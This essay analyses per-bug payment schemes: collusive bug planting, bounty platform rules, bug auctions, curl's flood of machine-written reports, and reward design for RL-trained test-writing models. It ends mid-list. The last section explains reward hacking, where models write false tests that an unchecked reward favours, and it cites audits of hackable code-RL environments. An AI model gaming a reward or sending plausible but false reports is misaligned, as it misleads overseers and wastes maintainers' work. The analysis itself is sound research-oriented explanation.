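Let *a* be the tester's payment for each counted bug and *c* the developer's, as in the earlier table of payoffs. Let *n* be the number of bugs that the company counts, *e* the cost of the pair's effort in planting, reporting and repairing them, *p* the chance that somebody catches the pair, and *L* what the two would lose between them if caught. Planting pays when

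*n* (*a* + *c*) > *e* + *p* *L*

Damon and the tester would together receive $280 for 14 bugs at $20 each. If the plan takes an hour of their combined time, which they value at $50, they gain $230. If they would lose $20,000 in wages when the company fired them both, the plan is worthwhile for them as long as the chance of getting caught is below 1.15%, since $230 is 1.15% of $20,000. If the company counted only the two underlying mistakes, they would receive $40, less than the $50 their time is worth.

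A company cannot easily solve the problem by lowering the payments. A real bug takes more work than a planted one, because the tester has to search for it and the developer has to work out its cause. Any bonus large enough to make that work worthwhile is more than enough to make planting bugs worthwhile. The company therefore has to deter planting mainly through penalties, which are hard to impose because developers often make small mistakes. A manager who finds "Or" where "And" should be cannot tell whether the error was deliberate.

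The formula leaves out conscience, which can also deter people from cheating. On The Daily WTF, one reader wrote that he could never write bad code for extra money, and another said that ten dollars a bug was too little to tempt him. But conscience can weaken as cheating spreads. Damon held out until he saw his colleagues profit openly, which suggested that they were unlikely to get caught and that they did not think badly of each other.

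A reader who answered the first of these objections warned that people who would never plant a bug might still check their code a little less carefully if each mistake would later earn them money. They could do this without colluding with anyone, and a manager would have even more trouble detecting it.

Developers can also plant bugs without a partner. *You can't win* (Willison, 2002) quotes Joel Spolsky's complaint that software organizations reward programmers who write a lot of code and fix a lot of bugs, so programmers get ahead by submitting buggy code and then fixing it instead of taking the time to get it right. But a developer who works alone has to hope that a tester finds the bug. At Damon's company, another developer could also have claimed it first from the unassigned list. A tester who knows about the bug in advance will certainly find it, and can tell the developer as soon as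 it is listed.

### Limiting which bugs count

Some readers thought the CTO's scheme had worked. For about three days, testers and developers found and fixed real bugs faster than usual at $20 each, and the company lost money only because it kept paying after the real bugs had run out. One reader on The Daily WTF proposed turning the bonuses on when the company had more than 50 outstanding bugs and off when it had none.

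The bonuses for the first three days look cheap. Damon's company might have paid $100 for five bugs that a tester found and a developer fixed on the second day, and some of those bugs could have cost far more if customers had run into them. But we can't tell from the story how many of the bugs mattered, or how many the staff would have fixed that week anyway.

A bonus offered only some of the time also gives people a reason to wait for it. Another reader expected developers to do nothing for months until enough bugs had piled up to open the market. With a threshold of 50, a team with 45 bugs would earn nothing for repairing five of them, but if it let six more accumulate, it could earn a bonus for repairing all 51.

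The company could instead pay developers only for bugs that were already in the tracking system when it announced the scheme. Nobody could earn that bonus by planting a new bug if the announcement came as a surprise. But the testers have already found those bugs, so this gives them no reason to look for others. A reader on The Daily WTF suggested a softer version, with a bonus that is larger for older bugs and shrinks as the number of repairs grows. A pair who planted a bug would then have to leave it in the program longer to earn much, which raises the chance that someone else finds or repairs it.

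The company could also refuse to pay developers for repairing their own code. Most tracking and version control systems record who changed each line, so a manager could check this. Two developers could get around the rule by repairing each other's planted bugs, but the agreement would then involve one more person.

### A developer who paid his testers

Raymond Chen of Microsoft tried a scheme that removed the shared profit. For each bug he fixed in his own code, he paid the tester who had found it. He describes the scheme in *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009), written more than a decade later.

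Since the tester's gain is the developer's loss, a planted bug would earn the pair nothing. Chen also had a reason to prevent bugs, because each one he avoided saved him a payment. Under the scheme at Damon's company, Damon would have lost a chance at a $10 bonus for each bug he avoided.

Splitting one problem into two reports also becomes harder. The tester still gains from this, but the developer who reads both reports would now be penalized twice and so has a reason to object.

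Chen owed money only for bugs he fixed, so he could still avoid paying by resolving a real bug as "invalid" or "won't fix". He likes to think that he decided on technical merit. The tester could also see the resolution and would reopen the report if it was bogus.

This check works better against "invalid" than against "won't fix". A tester who can repeat a crash has strong evidence that the bug is real, but a developer who marks it "won't fix" already agrees that it exists and claims only that it isn't worth repairing. Reopening a report also takes time. A tester who values an hour at $50 would spend $12.50 worth of time on a 15-minute argument to win $5 for a bug. And reopening a report only sends it back to the developer, so if neither gives way, someone else would need to decide.

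Chen paid more for better bugs, to encourage testers to look for those instead of minor ones. This helps, but if the developer also judges the quality, he can save money by underrating a bug he has fixed. The tester cannot correct that by reopening the report, because "fixed" is the right resolution.

Chen thinks he paid out a few dozen rewards, which he attributes to the project's small size. His Microsoft post is good evidence that a willing developer can run such a scheme without anyone abusing it. But he does not report how many bugs testers found before he started, how large the payments were or what the testers thought. The only evidence of his honesty is his own account, which he hedges. He also chose to pay, whereas a developer whose employer imposed the payments could not stop as easily when they became expensive, and might care less about treating the testers fairly.

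### Fines and shared pots

Readers of the column suggested imposing something similar on whole teams. On The Daily WTF, one proposed that the programmer pay the tester $10 for each bug, and that the tester pay the company $100 for each bug that reached customers. The second payment discourages testers from hiding bugs as a favour. A developer would give at most $10 to keep a bug off the record, while the tester would give up $10 and risk having to pay $100.

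Others replied that the staff would quit. A reader who claimed to have seen such a scheme wrote on The Daily WTF that nobody would agree to work on the difficult parts of the code and the testers would never approve a release. Both are sensible responses to the fines. A tester who expects even one bug to slip through loses $100 by approving a release and nothing by asking for another week.

Another reader described a scheme that he said had worked. The project had a fixed pot of money, say 20,000. Testers received a premium from it for each defect they found, and developers received whatever remained at the end of the project. Because the pot is fixed, testers and developers cannot increase their combined payout by planting bugs.

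A tester and a developer can still profit together from planted bugs, at the expense of the other developers. If ten developers share the remainder equally and the premium is $10, a planted bug earns the tester $10 and costs each developer $1. The tester and the developer who planted it together gain $9, which the other nine developers lose. The developer would profit only if the tester handed over more than $1. Damon's partner would not have needed to pay him anything, since the company paid both of them directly.

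The pot also makes it harder to keep bugs off the record. When a tester leaves out a bug, each developer gains only $1, too little to cover the tester's lost $10. All ten developers would have to contribute, and eleven people would find it difficult to keep the secret. The reader did not say how anyone judged that the scheme worked, so his report is only weak evidence for the idea.

### Supervisors and the people they supervise

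Economists have a general theory of these deals. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal version 1986) studied organizations in which an owner relies on a supervisor for information about a worker. Its central point is that coalitions among an organization's members can greatly reduce its efficiency by weakening supervision and communication.

In the model, the supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the worker can be, and can hide this proof but not forge it. A worker with an easy job wants the owner to believe it is hard and accept less effort, so the worker will pay the supervisor to hide the proof. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it.

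In software, the tester is the supervisor, the developer is the worker, and the proof is a bug that others can reproduce. With the $50 penalty and $10 bonus from the earlier example, the developer can pay the tester more than $10 to keep quiet about a bug and still lose less than $50. The company can prevent this by raising the tester's bonus to $50 or cutting the developer's penalty to $10. Cutting the penalty is cheaper, and the smaller bonus also gives the tester less reason to split one bug into several reports.

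Planting sets a limit in the other direction. If *d* is the change in the developer's pay for each counted bug, positive for a bonus and negative for a penalty, the company wants

0 ≤ *a* + *d* ≤ (*e* + *p* *L*) ÷ *n*

Below zero, the pair gains by leaving out a real bug. Above the upper limit, the pair gains by planting one.

| Scheme | Tester, *a* | Developer, *d* | The pair | What the pair can gain from |
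|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bonus, large penalty | +$10 | −$50 | −$40 | Hiding bugs |
| The developer pays the tester | +$10 | −$10 | $0 | Neither |
| Pot shared by ten developers | +$10 | −$1 | +$9 | Planting, if it costs less than $9 a bug |
| The company pays both | +$10 | +$10 | +$20 | Planting, if it costs less than $20 a bug |

These figures leave out the time a developer saves by not fixing a hidden bug. That saving gives the pair some reason to hide bugs even under Chen's scheme, as it would if there were no incentive payments.

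*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals that the supervisor and worker make before supervision begins. In the usual kind of collusion, they agree to misreport what the supervisor found. In the earlier kind, the worker pays the supervisor not to look. For example, a developer might ask a tester to leave an area alone for a week so that the tester finds no bugs to hide.

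They show that the owner can ignore this earlier kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. The same reasoning applies to a tester paid $50 per report. If a day of testing would probably turn up three bugs, a developer who wanted the tester not to look would have to make up for $150 in lost payments. If a week of hard work had only a one-in-ten chance of turning up a single bug, the tester would give up $5 on average and save a week's effort, so a small favour might be enough.

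Planted bugs fit neither description. The developer and tester at the lunch table agreed in advance, but the tester then tested the program and accurately reported a real bug. A manager checking the reports for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

An agreement to plant bugs is also easier to keep than one to hide them. A tester who has promised to hide a bug can still report it later and collect the bonus, so the developer has to trust the tester for as long as the bug exists. When a scheme pays both sides, the tester earns $10 for reporting a planted bug and the developer earns $10 for fixing it, so neither has a financial reason to back out.

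## Rules for paying outsiders per bug

A bug bounty is an offer to pay anyone who reports a new bug, usually a vulnerability, which is a bug that an attacker could exploit. In paid crowd testing, a company opens its program to strangers for a day or more and pays them for ordinary faults as well. Both pay per bug, as critics advise companies not to do with staff, but the working relationship is different:

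| | Staff testers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code? | Colleagues on the same project | People the finder usually doesn't know |
| Who judges the report? | Often the developer who has to repair the bug | The program's owner or a platform's reviewer |
| Can finder and author meet? | Every day, including at lunch | Only if they seek each other out |
| What else does the company want from them? | Coaching, documentation, slow investigations | Very little |
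| What do they earn if they find nothing? | Their salary | Nothing |

In the multitask model, pay per bug does harm because testers neglect their uncounted work, but outsiders have almost no such work. The company also cannot easily pay outsiders for their time, because it cannot see how hard they work. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes in Software Economies*, by Rao, Bacon and colleagues, points out that clients of Bugcrowd, a platform that connects companies with security researchers, pay for valid vulnerabilities and not for the effort of finding them.

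Paying outsiders makes collusion with developers harder but doesn't rule it out. In an open-source project, anyone may offer code, so one person could plant a bug under one name and report it under another. Mozilla's early bounty paid $500 and a T-shirt for a critical security bug. According to *A Market-Based Approach to Software Evolution* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2009), the finder must not have written, reviewed or otherwise contributed to the faulty code. This rule stops developers from collecting the reward directly, but they could still tip off a friend.

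### What counts as a valid report

Topcoder, a company that runs programming and testing contests, gave testers 24 hours to find bugs in a tool for launching its own contests. Topcoder's *Challenge Overview* allowed testers to report functional bugs, security bugs, user interface faults and suggestions. It excluded misspellings and purely cosmetic flaws, removing the easiest ways to raise a bug count.

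Each report had to include the steps and test data needed to reproduce the bug, a screenshot, a video and details of the tester's system. Testers lost 5 points for an incomplete report. These requirements make invented bugs harder to file and move some of the checking from the reviewer to the tester.

If the same fault appeared on several pages, the tester would probably get credit for only one report. This would have stopped a tester from filing hundreds of reports about careless input checking, as Bolton could have done with OpenEMR. In another hunt, Topcoder accepted misspellings but required each tester to put them all in one ticket. It counted only the ticket that listed the most errors, or the earliest if there was a tie, so splitting the list would have made each ticket less likely to win.

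Reviewers have to recognize when two reports describe the same bug. Topcoder (2016) told members about complaints that reviewers might have accepted bugs with names or descriptions similar to those of other bugs.

### First reporter only

When two testers reported the same bug, Topcoder credited whoever filed first. This kept testers from collecting extra payments by passing a bug to friends, and kept the client from paying twice for the same discovery. It also gave testers a reason to rush. A tester might file a bare title to claim a place in the queue and add the evidence later, so Topcoder prohibited editing reports after they were filed. Testers could explain a change in a comment, but a major change sent the report to the back of the queue.

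Cantina, a platform for security contests, divides the credit instead. According to Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution*, a serious finding earns 10 points if one person reports it, 4.5 points each if two do, and 2.7 each if three do. The order doesn't matter, so people have time to write good reports. These figures fit the formula

points each = 10 × 0.9^(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

where *n* is the number of people who reported the bug. The 0.9 makes the total fall from 10 to 9 to 8.1 points as reports accumulate. Somebody who alone has found a bug therefore loses a point by getting a friend to file it too. But if a rival has also found it, the finder would have 4.5 points alone and 5.4 together with the friend. The discount removes the gain from a second account only when the bug is otherwise unique.

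### Prices by severity

In the hunt for bugs in the contest tool, testers earned 15 points for a security bug, 10 for a functional bug, 5 for an interface fault and 1 for a suggestion. There were prizes for the top five testers. Everyone else received $1 per point for accepted bugs, up to the amount of the fifth prize. To win first or second prize, a tester needed at least seven accepted bugs and at least 80 points. A tester who reported only interface faults would have needed sixteen.

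As with staff, paying more for serious bugs draws testers away from trivial ones only if the higher price makes up for the extra time that serious bugs take. In a hunt on its backend services, Topcoder paid $10 for a blocking or critical bug, $8 for a major one, $5 for a minor one and $2 for an enhancement. A tester who could find three minor bugs in the time it took to find one blocking bug would earn $15 instead of $10. The gaps are wider in the points that Bugcrowd awards researchers. Its *Earning Cash Rewards* lists 40 points for a critical bug, 20 for a high-severity one, 10 for a moderate one, 5 for a low-severity one and none for a weakness that nobody can exploit.

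Wide gaps in pay between severity levels make it more profitable for outside testers to overstate severity, as staff testers can also do. At Topcoder, testers labelled their own reports, but reviewers could change the category, priority and severity.

### Penalties for bad reports

Without a penalty for invalid reports, a hunter has little reason to check a suspected bug before reporting it. Suppose one in five suspected bugs is real, checking one takes $20 worth of the hunter's time, and the company spends $50 checking each report. If the hunter reports five without checking them, the company spends $250 to find one real bug. Checking them first would have taken $100 worth of the hunter's time and earned the same reward.

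A penalty can change this choice. A hunter who sends a suspicion unchecked has a four-in-five chance of paying the penalty, so checking is cheaper once the penalty exceeds $25 ($20 ÷ 0.8).

Topcoder's penalty for a duplicate was 5 points, whatever the bug's category. If a new bug is worth *v* points, and the tester thinks there is a chance *p* that nobody else has reported it, filing pays when *p* × *v* is greater than (1 − *p*) × 5. The tester should therefore be surer about less valuable reports:

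| Category | Points for a new bug | Chance of being new that makes filing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 15 | More than 25% |
| Functional | 10 | More than 33% |
| User interface | 5 | More than 50% |
| Suggestion | 1 | More than 83% |

Topcoder's rules set no penalty for reports that the client rejected as "by design", "no repro", "not a bug" or "on hold". This protects testers who honestly misunderstand a feature, but it also lets testers quibble about the design without risk. Elsewhere, the same rules penalize all rejected issues, so a cautious tester might not have reported doubtful ones.

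Other platforms lower the hunter's reputation score. HackenProof, which runs bounties and security contests, does this when a hunter files several reports about one root cause. It also closes the extra reports and can close the valid one. The penalty matters much less to a newcomer than to a hunter who has spent years earning a good score.

### Appeals

Topcoder's hunt allowed no appeals. The project manager or the "copilot", who ran the contest, made the final decision, and anyone who reopened a closed report was disqualified. These rules prevent the kind of long arguments that staff testers and developers have over whether a behavior is "by design", but they leave testers no remedy if the reviewer makes a mistake.

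Bugcrowd lets the program's owner make the final decision on a report's status, but a researcher who has tried at least once to settle a dispute with the owner can ask Bugcrowd's support staff for help. At HackenProof, hunters can answer the judge while a contest report is under review. According to HackenProof's *contest phases*, the decision is final once the judge has closed the report.

### When the payer games the rules

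A company that both judges reports and pays for them can save money by judging harshly. In the bug hunt on the contest tool, the client would have saved $10 by regrading a $15 security bug as an interface fault. It could also have put a real bug "on hold", paid nothing and repaired it later. Topcoder's reviewers acted as intermediaries between the client and the testers, but only bugs the client accepted counted.

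Payers can also lose valuable reports without trying to cheat. In Evil Tester's *When Management Systems Restrict Testing* (2018), testing consultant Alan Richardson describes a crowd test that paid $5 per defect. The company wanted only functional defects in one part of its program. Richardson changed some of the requests the program sent to its server and could then see the details of every user in the test system. When he tried the live system, he could see real customers' details.

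Richardson reported this, but the crowd-testing firm rejected the report. He had to fight to get it passed on to the client, and succeeded by labelling it a "technical" defect. The client, which was interested only in functional defects, rejected it too. Richardson suspects they thought he was arguing for the money. He may eventually have been awarded the $5, but he doesn't think he received it, because it was below the minimum payout.

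He gives only his side of the story and doesn't name the company. The client had defined the scope narrowly to keep out unwanted reports, and the people applying the definition made no exception for a serious one about a leak of customer data. They probably didn't reject it to save $5. A staff tester could have told a developer about the leak in person.

Richardson also met the opposite restriction in bug bounties, which accepted only security bugs. In one program, a request that should have returned "not found" produced a server error and took about ten times as long as usual. He reported it as a possible way to overload the server, and admits that he was straining to fit it into the permitted category. The company rejected it. Rejected reports lower a tester's rating, which reduces their access to better-paid projects, so he expects testers to stay within the scope and not report other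 bugs.

### Bug auctions and attacks on them

One way to limit the payer's power is to give the decisions to somebody else. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, builds on a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Schechter, in which a trusted third party checks the reports, grades them and pays the testers. The reward starts at a minimum and rises until somebody reports a new bug, then drops back to the minimum. In Ozment's example, it starts at $100 and reaches $436 after two weeks without a report, which is a rise of $1 an hour. (The example describes the rise as $1 a day, but its sums use hours.)

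A tester who has found a bug can wait for a higher price, but somebody else may report it first. At $200, another hour's wait is worth $1, so it pays only if the chance of losing the bug to someone else in that hour is below 0.5%. The chance is larger still for obvious bugs, so testers should report those first and cheaply. A company can estimate its total bill as

cost = rate of increase × length of the auction + number of bugs × minimum reward

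For an auction that lasts 60 days, rises by $1 an hour and turns up 20 bugs, this comes to $1,440 + $2,000 = $3,440.

Ozment considers several ways in which testers could attack the auction:

- **Resale.** A tester reports a vulnerability, then sells it to criminals before the company has repaired it. Ozment would withhold part of the reward if anyone exploits the bug before the repair. This deters the tester only if criminals would pay less than the amount withheld.
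- **Collusion between testers.** Testers agree to wait until the reward reaches a certain level. Ozment would keep the number of testers secret and let them stay anonymous, so that a group cannot know whether it includes everyone or punish a member who breaks the agreement.
- **Collusion with an employee.** An engineer plants a subtle vulnerability for an outside tester to report. Ozment suggests penalties in employment contracts and sting operations, in which security staff pose as testers and try to tempt engineers. He doubts that a company could remove this risk completely.

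The company has five ways to cheat. It can refuse to pay for valid reports, or release an attack itself so that it can withhold part of a reward. It can also plant bugs and have an intermediary report them, either to bring a large reward back down, to use up the promised money and end the auction early, or to collect a generous opening reward that it had advertised to attract testers. The third party prevents the company from refusing to pay, and can hold the promised money in advance. Against planted bugs, Ozment relies mostly on the company's concern for its reputation, since each reported bug makes the product look less secure.

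Because the third party also knows less about the product than the company does, testers have to send a program that demonstrates the attack, which is easy to check but takes longer to write. Ozment analysed the auction only in theory, so we don't know which of these attacks would be common.

### Why reports decline after launch

The auction is attractive partly because an unclaimed reward might show how secure a product is. If nobody claims $1,000, finding a vulnerability probably costs more than that. This only holds if enough people are still looking, and evidence from real bounties suggests that many hunters stop looking.

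In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne, a platform many organizations use to run them. Most programs received a burst of valid reports within weeks of launch. After that, the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By that formula, a program receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Programs varied, and Twitter's rate stayed almost constant.

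The researchers explain the decline by what a hunter can expect to earn. The payoff from reaching the *k*th bug in one program is

*U*ₖ = *P*ₖ × *R*ₖ

where *P*ₖ is the probability of finding that many bugs and *R*ₖ is the cumulative reward for them. They estimated that *R*ₖ grows as *k*^1.40 and *P*ₖ falls as *k*^−1.85, so the payoff falls as *k*^−0.45. When *k* doubles, the cumulative reward rises by a factor of about 2.6, but the probability falls to 28% of its earlier value, and the expected payoff drops by 27%. Across all programs together, the payoff rises slightly with *k*, as *k*^0.19. A hunter does better by taking a few bugs from each of many programs than by exploring one deeply.

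Launches elsewhere also appeared to draw hunters away. In the researchers' simplest model, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program that month. Older programs lost fewer reports than newer ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The payoffs don't account for the time hunters spent searching, because the researchers had no data on it. The estimates show an association but don't prove that new programs caused the loss.

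These results support relying on a large, changing crowd rather than a few long-term hunters. The number of bugs found in a program grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, in proportion to that number raised to the power 1.10. Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new people, drawing attention to major updates and raising rewards temporarily when there is new code to examine. They also suggest cutting rewards when staff have more reports than they can handle.

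### Paying for deeper fixes

Outsiders are sometimes paid to fix bugs as well as report them. On Bountysource, users could offer a reward for fixing a bug in open-source software, and the people who had paid in voted on whether to accept the fix. A single payment gives the developer little reason to look beyond the reported symptom, because the hurried fix that checks only for Ctrl-X would earn as much as a proper one.

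Rao and colleagues at Harvard University and Google designed a payment rule to encourage developers to fix a bug's underlying cause. A developer receives the reward in equal installments, but if someone else submits a deeper fix, that person gets the remaining money. Suppose a $100 reward is paid at $10 a month. After four months, a related bug appears with its own $100 reward, and another developer submits a fix for both. The first developer keeps the $40 already paid, and the second receives the remaining $60 plus the new $100, spread over the next ten months. The first developer could have received the other $60 by fixing the root cause at the start.

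In the researchers' model, bugs that share a root cause, and the fixes for them, are strings of 0s and 1s of the same length. A fix works on a bug if it has a 1 everywhere the bug does. For the bug 1100, the shallow fix is also 1100, 1110 is a deeper fix, and 1111 fixes every bug with that root cause. Fixes with more 1s take at least as much work to write as fixes with fewer.

The payer can compare fixes without reading the code by running each one against all the bugs reported so far. A new fix replaces an old one if it handles every reported bug the old one did and at least one more. But this test can be wrong. Suppose fix 0011 repairs bug 0001, and then fix 1001 replaces it by repairing both 0001 and 1000. If bug 0010 appears next, the discarded fix would have prevented it, but the new one doesn't.

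The "lazy" version of the rule avoids some of these mistakes by freezing the disputed installments and keeping the old fix on a waiting list. It reinstates the old fix if it is needed for a later bug, and awards the money only when the root cause seems to have stopped producing bugs. This makes the decision more accurate, but developers wait longer to be paid.

In simulations, paying in installments encouraged deep fixes, and transferring the unpaid part to a later fix worked better still. Single payments produced deep fixes only when rewards were low, and users then had to wait a long time. The simulated developers chose the fix with the highest expected payoff. They did not collude, and each assumed that other people would do any later work on the same root cause. A real developer might submit a shallow fix, wait for the next reward and then replace the fix personally, losing nothing because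 the unpaid installments would transfer to the replacement.

### Machine-written reports and the curl project

All these rules are based on the assumption that writing a report takes some effort, but language models can now produce plausible reports with very little. Suppose a machine-written report has a 1% chance of earning $500, and the project spends $50 checking each one. The sender earns an average of $5 per report, while the project spends $5,000 on checks for each real vulnerability it finds. A fee of about $5 for each invalid report would remove the sender's profit. A loss of reputation may not, because the sender can open another account.

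curl, an open-source tool and library for transferring data that is built into a great many other products, started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the bounty had led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, although curl's HackerOne profile showed only $16,300. During 2025 the project received more and more "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports.

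Stenberg first tried milder remedies, as LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reported from one of his talks. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. People he banned for using AI could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped somewhat. He also said in the talk that every report arrived labelled critical.

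In January 2026 curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 16 January, some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, and the team took a good while to establish this. Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program would stop on 31 January, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports that the developers blamed the incentives for the abuse.

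At the same time, the project moved its vulnerability reports from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code. It soon moved back, still without paying rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, explains that GitHub didn't let the team publish invalid reports, label them as slop or discuss them without the reporter seeing. He also wanted to block abusive users, limit how often people could report and require a minimum account age. These penalties don't involve money, and the account rules make it harder to escape them by opening a new account.

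Reports fell sharply in February, but Stenberg wasn't sure whether this was because the money had gone or because people didn't know where to send them. The fall did not last. From March the volume was higher than before, and so was the quality, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The figures he gave over the following months were:

| Date in 2026 | Reports to curl |
|---|---|
| Week to 11 April | 7 reports, of which 1 was confirmed |
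| 14 May | 18 in 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier |
| Late May | More than one a day, or 4 to 5 times the rate in 2024 |
| 5 June | 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release |

The April figures come from Stenberg's newsletter of 11 April 2026. The May figures come from his newsletter of 18 May and from a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*. The June figure comes from Stenberg's newsletter of 5 June.

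Reports therefore kept flooding in after the bounty ended, though ending it may have helped to get rid of the worst ones. We can't separate the effect of ending the bounty from the effects of the AI tools, which improved over the same months, or of the two changes of platform. People who report for free can still earn public credit for a vulnerability, and some may just want to help.

Many of the newer reports describe something real that isn't a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 were "just a bug". An AI scanner made by Anthropic produced 45 findings in curl, of which the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its proposed repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A program that paid for every accurate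 report would have paid the scanner's operator for 41 findings, instead of the five it would have paid for if only vulnerabilities counted.

The project had no reward left to cut when it was overloaded, so it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), Stenberg describes the relief among the maintainers, who went back to reviewing new features. They had no emergencies and ignored the one report sent to Stenberg's private address. He couldn't yet tell whether the pause had left users exposed. In early October, the next release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them rated high.

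Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and only high and critical ones privately on HackerOne. Stenberg's *Category Archives* explains that in recent years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions as less than high, so opening these to everyone might spread the work. Critics worried that someone would underrate a dangerous bug and publish it, but Stenberg replied that researchers almost never understate a problem, a tendency that evidently doesn't depend on a cash reward.

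Anyone can now publicly challenge the team's severity rating, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. The team also cannot dismiss every minor vulnerability to save time. If it refuses to assign a real vulnerability an entry in the CVE list, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign one. Stenberg does intend to refuse more reports about strange combinations of options that no real application would use.

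He hopes public discussion will improve the fixes too. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby and cases the fixes missed. A shallow fix now quickly brings in more reports, which the same few maintainers have to check.

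## Rewarding a model for tests that expose failures

The curl maintainers had to check every machine-written report themselves. Researchers who train a language model to write tests can automate most of the checking, because a computer can run each test and record whether the program passes. This makes it easy to reward the model for every failure, but such a reward goes wrong in some of the same ways as a bonus for testers.

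The training method is reinforcement learning. The test-writing model receives a programming problem, usually with a program that may be faulty, and writes a test, which consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. A computer runs one or more programs on that input, compares their outputs with the expected one, and converts the result into a number, the reward. In the most common version, called GRPO, the model writes several tests for the same problem, and the training procedure compares each reward with the group's average. If four tests receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. The procedure then adjusts the model to write tests like the first more often and tests like the others less often.

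### Ten programs, three of them correct

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list, and ten programs attempt it. Three are correct. Five start with 0 as the largest number so far, so they print 0 when every number is negative. The other two ignore the last number in the list. The model chooses the list −3, −1, −2 as its input and might write either of these tests:

| Programs | Output | Test A expects −1 | Test B expects 7 |
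|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | −1 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 that start from 0 | 0 | Fail | Fail |
| 2 that ignore the last number | −1 | Pass | Fail |
| **Reward for failures alone** | | 5/10 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| **Reward with a soundness check** | | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 0 |

Test A is sound, which means that a correct program passes it. The five programs that start from 0 fail it, so it is an exposing test for them. Test B is false, since 7 isn't in the list, but a reward based only on failures is twice as high for Test B as for Test A. Any number that no program prints would get the same reward as 7, so training on this reward teaches the model to write wrong answers.

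The usual remedy is to run the test on a reference solution, a program that the researchers take as correct. If *R*(*x*) is the reference solution's output for input *x*, and *y* is the expected output in the test, then

reward = 0 if *R*(*x*) ≠ *y*; otherwise, faulty programs that fail ÷ all faulty programs

A false test is like a bogus bug report, because both indicate a fault in a program that may be working properly. A developer may spend a long time on a bogus report, but running a false test against the reference solution exposes it almost at once.

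Without the check, most of the reward could go to false tests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *ATGEN* that an untrained model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the right output in only 26.56% of its tests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 34.02%. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote new tests to catch wrong repairs that had passed the existing tests, and 61.9% of the new tests failed on the correct repair.

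The check is reliable only if the reference solution is right and each input has only one right answer. If a problem asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to ten, a correct program can choose a different pair from the reference solution and fail the test.

### Many tests for one fault

Sound tests can still be redundant. Report splitting has a counterpart here, in which a model writes several tests that hit the same fault. These three sets contain only sound tests for the ten programs:

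| Tests in the set | Exposing tests | Faulty programs exposed | Distinct faults exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lists of negative numbers, none with the largest number last | 5 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 2 |
| −3, −1, −2 and 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

A reward per exposing test ranks the first set highest, although it misses a fault, and ranks the single test that catches everything last. A reward per faulty program gives the first set 5/7, which is high for a set that finds half of the faults. A reward per distinct fault gives it 1/2. To rank the third set above the second, the researchers would also have to subtract a small penalty for each test.

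Faults are harder to count than programs, because a failed test doesn't show which mistake caused the failure. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this using wrong submissions to programming contests. It represents each program as a row of digits, with 1 for each failed test and 0 for each passed test. Suppose seven programs are meant to find the largest number in a list, but five start from 0 and two ignore the last number. On the lists (−3, −1, −2), (1, 2, 5) and (−3, −2, −1), the first five all have the row 1 0 1, and the other two have 0 1 1. These rows form a matrix, whose rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2.

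For each problem, Luo and colleagues kept only as many wrong programs as the rank, choosing ones that failed in different ways. This left less than 2% of the original submissions. Even the best of the models and methods they tried exposed only about 60% of these programs. A larger collection full of repeated mistakes would have produced higher scores.

The rank counts patterns of failure, so it can differ from the number of mistakes. A program that starts from 0 and also ignores the last number fails all three tests. Its row, 1 1 1, raises the rank to 3 without adding a new kind of mistake.

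### Paying for mutants

When researchers lack wrong programs, they can make some by altering a correct one. Each altered copy, called a mutant, has a small change such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test kills a mutant if the mutant fails it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that a set of tests kills. Some mutants can't be killed because the change doesn't affect any output, as can happen when "greater than or equal to" replaces "greater than" in a program that finds the largest number.

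Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, paid a model only for mutants that its earlier tests had missed. It wrote one test at a time, and each test had one of three outcomes:

- A test that failed on the correct program earned a penalty and ended the sequence.
- A sound test that killed no new mutant earned a penalty, which grew with the length of the sequence.
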